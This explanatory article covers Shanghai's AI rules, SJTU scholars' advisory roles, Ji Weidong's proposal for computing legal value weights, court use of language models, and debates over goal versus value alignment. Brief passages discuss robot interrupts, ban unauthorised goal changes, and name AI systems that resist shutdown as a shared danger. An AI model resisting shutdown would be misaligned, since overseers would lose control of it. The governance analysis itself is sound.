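# Shanghai Jiao Tong University scholars and AI governance in Shanghai

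## Shanghai's AI rules and the part SJTU scholars play in them

Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) is a public research university in Shanghai, one of several that advise the city on governing artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known scholar on the subject is Ji Weidong, a legal sociologist, who studies how law works in society as well as what its rules contain. According to SJTU's profile page *季卫东* (Ji's name in Chinese), he studied law at Peking University, received his doctorate from Kyoto University in 1993, taught at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008, and was dean of SJTU's law school from 2008 to 2018. He now directs the university's Center for AI Governance and Law, heads its China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies, and chairs the computational law branch of the China Computer Federation.

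Ji writes about how computers might handle legal argument and how states should govern advanced AI. It is hard to tell whether he or his colleagues helped make Shanghai's existing AI rules, because the city publishes its rules more readily than the names of the people who worked on them.

### How a city comes to have an AI law

China has no single AI statute. The national legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. Regulators have issued what the guide calls "small-incision" rules, each for one technology: recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, labels on AI-generated content in 2025, and companion chatbots in July 2026. General laws on cybersecurity, data security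 and personal information also apply. Legal 500 describes two model laws written by scholars, which have no legal force and were not led by SJTU. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one, and the other came from China University of Political Science and Law.

China still had no unified national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The article reported that China intended to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) had reported in July that China meant to speed up AI legislation. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress closed a session in which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. People's Daily Online's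 report, *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), mentions no AI law among the votes.

China's Legislation Law allowed Shanghai to regulate AI without waiting for the central government. It lets the people's congress of a province, or of a city with provincial rank such as Shanghai, pass local regulations that do not conflict with the constitution, national laws or the central government's administrative regulations. Shanghai's regulations are legally binding only within the city, and national rules override any that contradict them. According to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), Xi Jinping visited in April 2025 and urged Shanghai to take the lead in both developing and governing AI.

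### The 2022 Shanghai AI Regulation

By then Shanghai already had an AI law. The Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress passed the 2022 Shanghai AI Regulation on 22 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 October. It was China's first provincial-level AI regulation, according to a China Daily report that Asia News Network carried as *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (2022). Yan Rui, the standing committee's director of legal affairs, told reporters that its aim was to promote the industry. Consistent with that aim, most of the 72 articles in the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) concern computing power, data, money, skilled staff and the use of AI in factories, hospitals and city administration. The chapter on governance and security has seven articles,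 64 to 70, and a few clauses elsewhere also matter for governance.

Article 7 requires the city government to set up a committee of experts from universities, research institutes and companies to advise on major strategies and decisions for the AI industry. The committee cannot veto a plan, and the article does not require the government to reply when it decides against the committee's advice.

The committee appears to be older than the law. *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), a separate translation of the Regulation's opening articles by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it the Artificial Intelligence Strategy Advisory Expert Committee. A body with nearly the same name met in January 2019. *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019),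 a report by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, lists Mao Junfa, then a vice president of SJTU, among those present. The body met again in February 2022, seven months before the Regulation passed, and a vice mayor, Zhang Wei, pressed there for local AI legislation. The Commission's account, *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022), names ten members who joined the discussion but omits their employers. Ji is not among them, and the account does not credit any member with drafting the law.

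Article 66 provides for a different body, an expert committee on AI ethics, and gives it more to do. This committee:

- takes the lead in writing ethical guidelines;
- guides research on AI ethics in universities, institutes and companies;
- encourages companies to set up ethics safeguards of their own;
- assesses the potential risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety;
- advises government departments and others on ethical questions;
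- runs activities to raise public awareness.

All of this is advice, research and persuasion. If the committee concluded that a hospital's diagnostic system was dangerous, it could tell the health authorities, but Article 66 gives it no power to fine anyone or order the hospital to switch the system off. National rules have since gone further. According to Legal 500, trial measures in force since March 2026 require organisations to set up internal ethics committees and require outside experts to review certain high-risk work.

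The Regulation's main approach to risk is graded management, set out in Article 65. High-risk AI products and services go on a list and must undergo a compliance review based on the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability. For low- and medium-risk products and services, providers disclose beforehand and the authorities exercise control afterwards, so that trials can start early. The article does not define high risk and leaves the procedures to the municipal government, so a company could not tell from the Regulation alone which regime applied to its product.

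Article 65 also directs the government to "explore" sandbox regulation, in which a new product runs under supervision and under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time. The clause contains no entry conditions and no exemption from liability, so a company could not use it to demand a place in a sandbox. A more usable provision of the same article lets city departments list minor offences in AI development that will bring no administrative penalty, and deal with them through criticism, guidance and face-to-face meetings. Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer, defended this leniency to China Daily in 2022, arguing that research proceeds by constant mistakes.

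Two other clauses take a similar approach. Article 9 encourages any innovation that the law does not explicitly prohibit, and directs the city's economy and informatization department to explore a "negative list" for AI research and applications. Article 16 encourages, but does not require, makers of algorithms that affect the public interest to give the city evaluation reports and explain in plain terms what the algorithms are for and how they work.

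The Regulation's wording is firmer where individuals could be harmed. Article 67 forbids products that endanger public security, personal safety or privacy, that discriminate by sex, age, ethnicity, occupation or belief, or that use algorithms to cheat consumers on price. Article 69 bars employers from setting discriminatory conditions when they use AI to help with hiring, promotion or discipline. Article 70 requires providers of intelligent public services to give full consideration to the needs of older people, disabled people, women and minors, and to offer alternative services where these groups need them. But the Regulation has no chapter on legal liability and sets no fine for breaching any of these duties, so officials would have to use another law to punish a breach.

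In March 2026, the English text on the city's website was not marked as amended. The membership of the committees is less clear. Accounts of meetings name some members of the strategy committee, but no public list of the ethics committee has come to light. The agenda for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's 2024 rule of law forum, *2024世界人工智能大会法治论坛*, lists Shi Weidong, a full-time vice president of the Shanghai Law Society, as deputy director of the city's expert committee on AI ethics and governance, apparently the Article 66 body. Shanghai sometimes publishes such lists. In November 2021, the economy and informatization commission named all 31 experts on a new data-trading committee in *上海市经济信息化委关于印发第一届上海市数据交易专家委员会专家名单的通知* (2021).

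### Soft law from the World AI Conference

Besides the Regulation, Shanghai has produced soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and standards that call for compliance but carry no legal penalty. Much of it comes out at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in the city.

On 2 July 2019, some weeks before the 2019 conference, the city launched an expert committee on security in the AI industry, built on the older strategy committee. The city also issued an initiative with eight objectives, including privacy protection, fair algorithms, transparent supervision and peaceful use, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). Shi Weidong attended that launch too.

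The *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* followed on 30 August, at the conference's rule of law forum. The website of Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, published them as an image inside an article, and CSET translated them in January 2020. CSET's editors note that the text has no named authors and lists only the conference as its issuer. At the same forum, the Shanghai Law Society released a blue book on AI and the rule of law, as the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality announced in *Blue book on global AI rule of law released* (2019).

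The 2019 guidelines address lawmakers and regulators more than companies. They take up five areas of risk and propose a legal response to each:

| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Technical assessment of key applications; explainable design; supervision by both government and industry |
| Data | Stricter enforcement; graded management of personal and important data |
| Intellectual property | Wider patent protection for algorithms; protection for AI-made works that qualify as original |
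| Jobs and income | Assessment of employment risks; retraining; more redistribution |
| Liability | Responsibility for designers, producers, operators and users according to fault |

The guidelines' proposals on liability are the most specific. They treat an AI product as a "tool", not a legal person. Designers, producers, operators and users would each pay in proportion to their fault, and if someone hacked the system, the hacker would pay. The guidelines suggest insurance to spread the cost of hazards that nobody could have predicted when the product was at an early stage.

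The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *人形机器人治理导则* (Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance) came out at the rule of law forum in July 2024, where Shi Weidong presented them. A repost on the portal NetEase contains the full text and credits the Shanghai Law Society. Five bodies signed the guidelines: the Shanghai Law Society, a humanoid robot innovation centre run jointly by the national and local governments, the Shanghai AI Industry Association, the city's technical committee on AI standards, and a research base of the Shanghai courts in Jiading district. SJTU did not sign. Under the closing articles, the forum handles later revisions, other organisations may add their names, and signatories carry out the guidelines voluntarily.

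Several of the thirty articles are broad statements of purpose, such as the call in Article 6 for robots to follow human values and ethical principles. Others are specific enough to guide an engineer. A robot should carry out its tasks by rules set in advance and should not change its goal or method without authorisation (Article 19). Developers should build in a warning procedure and a background interrupt so that they can stop a robot that its user can no longer control and that is breaking, or may be about to break, the law or ethical norms (Article 22). Other provisions cover safety checks from design to scrapping, a regular public report on the safety of humanoid robots worldwide, and education to keep users from inappropriate emotional dependence on a machine.

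Documents of this sort may not change anyone's conduct. Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *论软法的实施机制* (On the Implementation Mechanisms of Soft Law, 2024) that AI ethics norms suffer from an "effectiveness deficit": institutions put much effort into writing them, but compliance is low. Shen relies on other people's counts and tests. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had collected more than 160 sets of AI guidelines by 2020 and found enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Researchers at North Carolina State University gave eleven short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Some participants were told to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, and the rest never saw it. The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference. That was a general code for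 computing professionals, so the result applies to Shanghai's guidelines only by analogy, but the study is one of the few direct tests of whether such documents affect decisions.

Shen gives seven causes. Nobody can enforce the norms, their wording is abstract, and there are too many overlapping sets of them. Companies have little motive to comply when speed brings profit. Some compliance depends on earlier violations, as when firms develop privacy-protecting techniques with data they gathered by intruding on people's privacy. Business and science also follow their own logic, over which ethics has little influence; Shen borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. Underlying all this, he sees a widespread belief that AI's advance is inevitable and that society can only adapt.

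He would still keep the norms, for five reasons. Institutions can write and revise them faster than a legislature can pass a statute. They can fit a particular technology that a uniform law would fit badly. They leave room for government and companies to experiment together. A norm with wide support puts pressure on those who ignore it, and it can apply across borders where national law cannot. He also thinks the norms have had some effect already. Google reports each year on how it applies its AI principles, and several large companies have begun to try out standard data sheets that describe a training dataset's contents.

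He proposes outside support for the norms, such as certification, public procurement that favours compliant products, lighter supervision for companies that behave well, precise benchmarks for each use, and the absorption of soft norms into binding law. Shanghai has a basis for some of these measures. Article 46 of the Regulation has public bodies take the lead in buying "safe and reliable" AI products, which could reward compliance if buyers made it a condition. The city's standards committee signed the robot guidelines and could turn the interrupt in Article 22 into a technical specification, although the guidelines do not commit it to doing so. The call for human values in Article 6 would be much harder to turn into a specification.

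### Where SJTU scholars appear

The best-documented tie between SJTU and the city's AI policy is Ji's advisory post. His university profile lists him as a consultant to the expert committee of Shanghai's national pilot zone for new-generation AI. The profile does not link this committee to the two that the Regulation provides for, or give the dates of his appointment. The post shows that Ji has a channel to the people who run the zone, but the profile does not record any advice he gave.

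The same profile shows a second, more indirect link. Ji heads the sociology of law branch of the Shanghai Law Society, which is the first signatory of the humanoid robot guidelines and the organisation most visible in Shanghai's AI soft law. No source ties him to the guidelines, however, and a society of this size can issue a text without consulting every branch head.

SJTU scholars appear more often as speakers and outside advisers. Mao Junfa attended the 2019 strategy meeting, but the city's account does not make clear whether he was a committee member or a guest. In June 2026, two SJTU law professors spoke at a symposium on AI legislation and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. Li Xueyao asked whether agents had really disrupted legal theory and urged colleagues to study China's own regulatory experiments. Lin Huanmin discussed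 contracts that agents conclude for their users, and called for clear limits on the contracts' legality and remedies for users (Fudan University, *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2026). *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a report on the ethics of superintelligence that 杨, 陈 and colleagues at Fudan prepared a month later for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), lists SJTU's Yan Hongxiu as an expert adviser but not as a writer. For the 2024 forum that released the robot guidelines, the WAIC agenda lists speakers from several universities but none from SJTU.

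In February 2026, the United Nations General Assembly named Song Haitao to its 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026). Song heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and the university counts him as one of its own. His appointment reflects his standing in the field but doesn't show who wrote Shanghai's rules.

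No source names an SJTU scholar as a drafter of the 2022 Regulation, the two 2019 texts or the humanoid robot guidelines. This is only weak evidence that none took part, because the sources don't name individual drafters from other universities either. The 2019 guidelines were published without named authors, the 2024 guidelines list only institutions, and the Regulation is the collective act of a legislature. An SJTU professor may have written part of any of these texts without any public record of it. The published record, though, shows SJTU only as an adviser and commentator on Shanghai's AI rules.

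## Ji Weidong's proposal for modelling legal argument on a computer

In 2019 the law journal *法学研究* published Ji Weidong's article *人工智能时代的法律议论* (Legal Argumentation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence). Ji asks whether a computer could model the exchange of reasons between the parties to a case, and what lawyers would have to prepare first. As part of his answer, he proposes a way to calculate value weights, numbers that express how much one legal principle counts against others in a decision.

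### The worry about court AI

Ji thinks computers can help judges treat like cases alike and make rulings easier to predict. But if courts used AI to remove subjective influences from legal argument, they would also remove the argument itself. When software has already extracted the questions, models and methods from past data, the parties have less room to argue and bargain, and the judge has less discretion.

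Ji calls the next step the paradox of algorithmic dictatorship. Outsiders cannot check why an opaque algorithm reached a result, so a system meant to be wholly objective becomes wholly subjective. More data would not necessarily help, because statistics can correct individual mistakes but can also preserve systematic ones. Ji also considered China's court data at the time poor and inconsistently formatted.

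### Interpretation and argumentation

This worry rests on a distinction between legal interpretation and legal argumentation (法律议论). Nineteenth-century legal scholars understood interpretation as a syllogism in which the statute is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the judgment is the conclusion. A computer can handle this easily as long as the rule yields only one answer.

Argumentation begins where people can defend more than one answer. In argumentation, a claim is justified when nobody has an objection left, whether or not the claim follows from a rule. Ji takes four features of argumentation from the Japanese legal philosopher Inoue Tatsuo: people argue only about claims in dispute, they argue only with those who disagree, whoever disagrees must give reasons, and both sides may appeal to ideas they share.

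To put this into a form a computer can process, Ji uses a scheme from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Each step of an argument contains a claim, facts, grounds, proof and rebuttal, plus a variable for how reliable the step is. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that the rent can wait until June, then sues for it in April. The tenant's claim is that the rent is not yet due, and the supporting fact is the landlord's message. The grounds are a rule that people may not go back on a statement someone else has relied on, and the proof is the statute or earlier case that establishes the rule. The landlord's rebuttal might be that the tenant never relied on the message.

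A lawsuit consists of many such steps. At each turn a party may make a claim, concede, deny, present a rule, argument or rebuttal, or withdraw. Ji calls the set of permitted moves a communication protocol. The protocol also allocates chances to speak and the burden of proof, which limits how much of the court's time a dispute can take.

### From principles to topics

Ji uses legal topics, the stock points from which lawyers argue, to decide which reason should win, since the protocol does not settle this. In 1971 the German scholar Gerhard Struck published a catalogue of 64 such topics. Some are technical, such as "a later law repeals an earlier one" (number 1). Others concern procedure, such as hearing the other side (7) and not judging one's own case (8). Another calls for drawing lots when something cannot be divided (15). Ji matches many of the topics to the American legal philosopher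 Lon Fuller's eight standards for good law, which include clarity, stability and publicity. He concedes that the catalogue is untidy and is a subjective hypothesis.

Ji also shows how a vague principle can break down into more definite tests. Good faith includes the rule against contradicting oneself, which has its own conditions. In the landlord's case, a court would ask whether the tenant would lose more if the landlord could go back on the message than the landlord would lose by having to honour it. The tenant's position is stronger if the message had stood for a long time, or if the tenant would otherwise have no remedy. Even a heavy loss to the landlord may not matter if the landlord had an improper purpose.

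Topics can also conflict. Struck's number 39 protects reliance, while number 46 allows exceptions in extreme misfortune, so a landlord facing ruin could cite number 46 against number 39. A computer would need some way to rank them.

### Calculating the weights

Ji borrows the idea of a value function from Hirata Hayato, a Japanese scholar who began working on it with mathematicians in 2006. Hirata treats a legal value judgment as a function of two variables, the lawyer and the legal environment. In civil trials, the principles of fairness, impartiality, speed and economy operate on both variables. Ji works through a method for setting weights but gives no equation for the function.

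His example has six unnamed topics, labelled A to F here. Lines representing logical or rhetorical relations join A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. The simplest weight for a topic is the number of lines that meet at it, so C has the highest weight, four.

Ji next gives each topic the sum of its neighbours' link counts, because a link to a well-connected topic might count for more than a link to an isolated one. F is linked to D and E, which have three links each, so F scores 6. C is also linked to D and E, but its other two neighbours, A and B, have only one link each. It therefore scores 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, and D and E overtake it with 9 each. Repeating the step, and rescaling each time so that the top score is 1, brings the scores towards a fixed pattern. Sociologists use this measure, called Bonacich centrality, to find influential people in a network.

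| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of neighbours' links | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| The same, divided by 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Settled values as Ji printed them | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Settled values, recomputed | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The printed value for C is wrong. A and B have identical positions in the network, and so do D and E, so the settled scores involve only four unknowns: a (for A and B), c, d (for D and E) and f. Each further pass multiplies all of them by the same factor, λ (the eigenvalue):

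- λa = c
- λc = 2a + 2d
- λd = c + d + f
- λf = 2d

If c and d are both 1, then a = 1/λ and f = 2/λ, and the second and third equations both become λ = 2 + 2/λ. The positive solution is λ = 1 + √3, about 2.73, which gives 0.37 for A and B and 0.73 for F, as Ji printed. C, D and E tie exactly. The printed 0.89 is 8/9 rounded, which is C's score after a single weighted pass, so a figure from that pass was probably put in the final row by mistake. C and D swap places at every pass (8 against 9, then 26 against 23, then 62 against 67), and the relative gap between them shrinks towards zero.

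C therefore ties with D and E for first place, whereas Ji ranks it third. The correction does not affect the method, but it removes the example's most striking result, that the topic with the most links falls behind two others. D and E still benefit from their well-connected neighbours, since they match C with one link fewer. Ji is also right that the method narrows the gap between top and bottom, which is 0.75 when one simply counts links and 0.63 at the settled values.

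### Does "often connected" mean "should weigh more"?

Even a correct calculation measures only how topics are connected in what people have said or written. Ji wants to use such numbers in legal value judgments. He suggests computing a principle's weight from how often lawyers and courts cite it and how often it appears in the mass media and online opinion.

Also in 2019, Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University, complained in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* that much Chinese scholarship combined AI and law arbitrarily. Ji insists that his borrowing from network analysis is not far-fetched. He cites James Fowler and colleagues, who mapped the citations among 26,681 American court opinions from 1791 to 2005 and checked the resulting ranking against common sense and other measures. Their study is decent evidence that centrality can identify the precedents judges rely on. Ji's scheme has trouble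 with the separate question of whether judges ought to rely on them.

Inoue holds that people argue only about claims in dispute. If so, a principle that everyone accepts will seldom come up, and the network could give the ban on judging one's own case a low weight because nobody disputes it. The links also have no sign or direction, so a topic that regularly defeats its neighbours scores the same as one that regularly loses to them. The network gives each topic one weight for all cases, although Ji's own tests for the rule against self-contradiction depend on who stands to lose what.

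Yu Chengfeng of Beihang University had raised a deeper objection in *法律的"死亡"* (The "Death" of Law, 2018). Yu argues that law keeps expectations stable by not learning from facts. A ban on bribery, for example, remains in force even if many officials take bribes. In Yu's view, law would lose this distinctive function if machine learning took over. Ji, by contrast, welcomes argumentation as the part of law that learns. The two views are compatible if people decide what the law should learn, but people do not make that decision when a weight updates automatically from citation counts.

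Media frequency is the weakest of the inputs Ji proposes for the weights. Xie, He and colleagues treated public sentiment as an improper influence when they tested how language models decide Chinese labour disputes. They added social media sentiment as outside pressure, compared the outcomes with 10,000 real judgments, and reported significant safety vulnerabilities. Ji would deliberately use a similar signal to set the weights. Yet Ji warns elsewhere in the article that drama and fear distort how the public ranks risks, which is a good reason not to use media frequency.

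The numbers would not remove discretion either, because someone must choose which documents to count and what qualifies as a link. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that proposals to have language models find the ordinary meaning of legal texts similarly highlight how many discretionary decisions the method needs. Ji's network is more defensible as a map of the arguments that lawyers tend to raise together. A judge could use it to check for a neglected topic, and the parties could dispute any weight attached to it. If the weights were fixed before the hearing and hidden in software, they would bring back the problem Ji started with.

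### Common sense, then and now

In 2019 Ji wrote that legal dialogue systems reasoned badly because they lacked common sense, and that building a large enough database of everyday knowledge was a huge task with no end in sight. Given a question with no set frame, a machine would try to work through every possibility and never finish. It also could not connect its symbols to things in the world. Shown a large grey animal, a system of the time could only give probabilities, such as 92% elephant and 8% rhinoceros. Ji allowed that deep learning from images, behaviour and language might one day bring a major advance.

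A year later Chiou Wen-tsong of Academia Sinica in Taiwan was less sceptical. In *第二波人工智慧知識學習與生產對法學的挑戰* (2020), Chiou argued that machine learning could acquire tacit knowledge if its examples were broad enough, and that it could also imitate legal argument, as well as people's bad habits and errors. Language models have largely proved him right, since they acquired much of their everyday knowledge from text, without the hand-built database that Ji thought necessary.

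Large language models also offer the consistency that Ji hoped to get from court AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. A model can be consistently wrong, though, and the study measured accuracy against the judges' average.

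Results on applying the law are more mixed. Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, describes LawBench, a Chinese test on which models predicted sentences and calculated criminal damages remarkably well but were much worse at citing or applying specific articles. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) finds that specialised Chinese models such as LaWGPT and HanFei lack explicit mechanisms for rigorous reasoning and normative judgment. That criticism does not extend to the best general models. *ChJGBench* (2026) also tests models on writing judgments, using two legal models and seven general ones.

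### AI in Chinese courts

Chinese courts already use language models on a large scale. Shenzhen's courts introduced a system for civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. Wu Lingshan of Southern Metropolis Daily reports in *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), citing the courts' white paper, that the system had helped judges review 609,000 case files and draft 678,000 documents by the end of August 2026.

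Before a hearing, the system can summarise the disputed issues and prepare an outline. Afterwards, it drafts the judgment from the findings, legal basis and outcome that the judge has already settled. The design rules out "one-click" conclusions, but drafting can be almost that automatic. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described a judge named Zhao who used the system to produce more than 70% of a draft and called the reasoning and outcome "highly satisfactory".

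Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found the same order of work in their study of Shenzhen: the judge decides, the model writes reasons for the decision, and the judge revises them. This reverses Ji's account, in which the reasons lead to the decision. Liu and Li suggest that judges who read a model's arguments for what they already believe may become more entrenched in their errors and biases. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence of this.

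Ji's original worry applies more to the stage before the hearing, when a list of issues generated by software can narrow the argument without deciding anything. In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* (2026), Chen Bing and Xu Qidi of Nankai University describe a similar danger. They write that ranking cases and summarising evidence, which look like clerical work, affect the order in which judges receive information. They would let AI search, summarise and suggest, and would give the parties a right to know about and challenge any output that materially affects the judgment. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the Xiamen Maritime Court ruled in 2025 that lawyers must fully disclose their use of AI in civil proceedings.

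Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The white paper also reports that the rate of appeals fell by 48% and the rate of reversals and retrials by 65%, but it attributes these results to management reforms and specialised adjudication as well as AI. The figures do not show whether the parties had a better chance to argue. By September 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying out the system's functions, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

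The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must never replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported. The court is now drafting an opinion on AI-assisted adjudication, separate from its September 2026 opinion on disputes about AI products and services.

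The court reports in *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), its account of two consultation meetings on the draft, that some courts are testing its own large model, trained on laws, judicial interpretations and a large number of cases. Neither this account nor Wu's report on Shenzhen mentions a catalogue of topics or value weights, so there is no sign that the courts took up Ji's method. The experts at the meetings included Li Xueyao, apparently the SJTU law professor who spoke at the Tongji symposium, although the court does not name Li's employer. The participants agreed that courts must put the quality of judgments ahead of efficiency, and suggestions from the government departments present included giving the red lines their own chapter.

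## Ji Weidong and his colleagues on governing advanced AI

Ji has also long written about AI policy outside the courts. In 2019, the journal 东方法学 (Oriental Law) published his article on the ideas, law and policy of AI development. In *The Change of Judicial Power in China in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Ji (2021) wrote that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, was imminent. By 2026 he was speaking about how the world should govern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also co-chairs the board of the Global AI Network, which United Nations University (UNU), a research body of the UN, launched in 2024.

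The fullest account of Ji's current position is *Why AI Governance is a Marathon*, a May 2026 UNU blog post about his keynote at Tech Week Shanghai. The post summarizes the keynote without quoting him directly. It attributes some arguments to him by name and leaves others unattributed, so part of the reasoning may not be his.

### Three models of regulation

Ji's main claim is that AI is developing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. According to figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which UNU cites in support, companies invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, and AI safety incidents rose by more than 55% that year. Ji advises patience because the legal and corporate systems that followed the Industrial Revolution took decades to settle, and he expects those for superintelligence to take decades too. The comparison is not very reassuring, because legislators who regulated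 factories decades late still had time to correct their mistakes, and legislators might not have that time with superintelligence.

UNU then compares the EU, the United States and China, and concludes that none of their models is enough on its own. Shen Wei, a law professor at SJTU, and Chenxu Anli, a doctoral student there, had made a similar comparison in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (The Two-Way Interaction of International and Domestic AI Law, 2025).

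| | Main laws and initiatives UNU names | UNU's assessment | Shen and Chenxu's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation, Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act | Influential standards, but costly for small firms | Systematic, but slow to adapt |
| United States | CLOUD Act, Data Free Flow with Trust | Fast development, but fragmented rules and powerful companies | Open to innovation, but weak on risk |
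| China | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law | Basic safeguards with room for data markets | Quick to respond, but less systematic |

UNU lists drawbacks for the EU and the United States but none for China. Its examples are mostly laws on data and online platforms. They omit the EU's AI Act, and Data Free Flow with Trust began as a Japanese proposal. UNU's references include a report of a keynote by Ji at a Global Data Week event, which may explain the emphasis. Shen and Chenxu discuss the AI Act and China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which by their count went from consultation to implementation in about three months.

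### Goal alignment

Many researchers hope to make advanced AI safe through value alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people value. Ji objects that values differ between civilisations, so a single ethical framework for all AI would be conceptually fragile and countries would fight over it. He instead proposes "goal alignment", under which AI systems should be predictable, auditable, controllable and structurally safe in every jurisdiction, whatever people there believe.

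UNU reports that Ji would divide the work three ways:

- Governments set binding minimum standards, including safety thresholds for sending data abroad, and hold companies accountable for their algorithms. They also build test environments and regulatory sandboxes together with companies.
- Companies turn the rules into engineering, through system design, internal audits and recognised technical standards.
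- International organisations harmonise standards, make certificates valid across borders and promote digital literacy.

Other Chinese scholars share Ji's doubts about value alignment. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University call it the dominant approach to AI ethics in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* (2026), but warn that AI may also pass values to people.

Contrary to Ji, Gan and Peng (2026) think AI can follow a value that all humanity shares, which they call natural justice in *The goal of AI value alignment*. In game-theoretic terms, an agent should cooperate in the first round and afterwards reward or punish others for what they did. If it betrayed someone in the last round, it should correct its behaviour. They derive this rule in three ways, one of which is to look for overlap between the world's moral views. But the rule does not define betrayal. If one country restricts chip exports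 and calls it self-defence, and another calls it an attack, both can retaliate and believe they are following natural justice. Ji's point about differing values therefore still applies.

### Who decides what is safe?

Goal alignment has the same problem. Suppose a welfare office buys software that refuses every claim from one district. The software behaves the same way each time, keeps a full log and stops when an official switches it off, so it is predictable, auditable and controllable. Whether it is also safe depends on how much the harm to the claimants matters, and an engineer cannot judge that without a view of what the state owes them.

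The word "controllable" also leaves open who is in control. Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, considers this the main issue. In *人工智能的隐晦政治* (2026), a Chinese translation of his critique of value alignment, he argues that humans still control AI, but that this control belongs to a few powerful actors who make decisions undemocratically. Making AI more obedient to its owners would not change that. Cugurullo wants citizens to steer AI's development and to be able to stop it from the start.

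Ji's earlier work also suggests that value judgments cannot be put aside. In his 2019 article on legal argumentation, he wrote that value judgment should take priority over logical inference when a computer models a legal decision, because otherwise the argument might never end. He wanted discussion of risk regulation to be more expert and less political, but wrote that carefully considered values should come first even there. An audit of an AI system is a decision about risk, so the same ought to apply to it.

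Ji's best reply would be that people can share a procedure without sharing values. According to the same article, a fair procedure can make a ruling legitimate even when logic alone cannot settle the case. By the same reasoning, China and the United States could agree on how to test whether a model shuts down when told to, or on a format for reporting accidents, while disagreeing about free speech.

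This has some precedent. Shen and Chenxu note that China, the United States and European countries all signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which calls for safe, human-centred and accountable AI. But the declaration is not binding, and each government can decide for itself what "human-centred" means.

The reply is most convincing for dangers that every government fears, such as a system that resists being shut down. It is less convincing for a filter that removes political posts, which one government may see as a safety feature and another as censorship. An audit could confirm that the filter works as designed, but the two governments would still disagree about whether it should exist.

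A fair procedure must also give the people it affects a chance to be heard. Hearing the other side is one of the legal topics in Ji's 2019 article, yet in UNU's account of his framework the public has no task of its own. Shen and Chenxu give the public a larger role, favouring the open consultations and social surveys proposed in the Shanghai Declaration, which the 2024 World AI Conference issued.

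### Accelerationism and "Washington Consensus 2.0"

Shared procedures for advanced AI would achieve little without the United States, where many leading developers are based. Ji gives a bleak account of recent American policy in *加速主義* (Accelerationism), an essay in the June 2026 issue of the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 (Twenty-First Century). He based it on his talk at a University of Hong Kong forum in October 2025.

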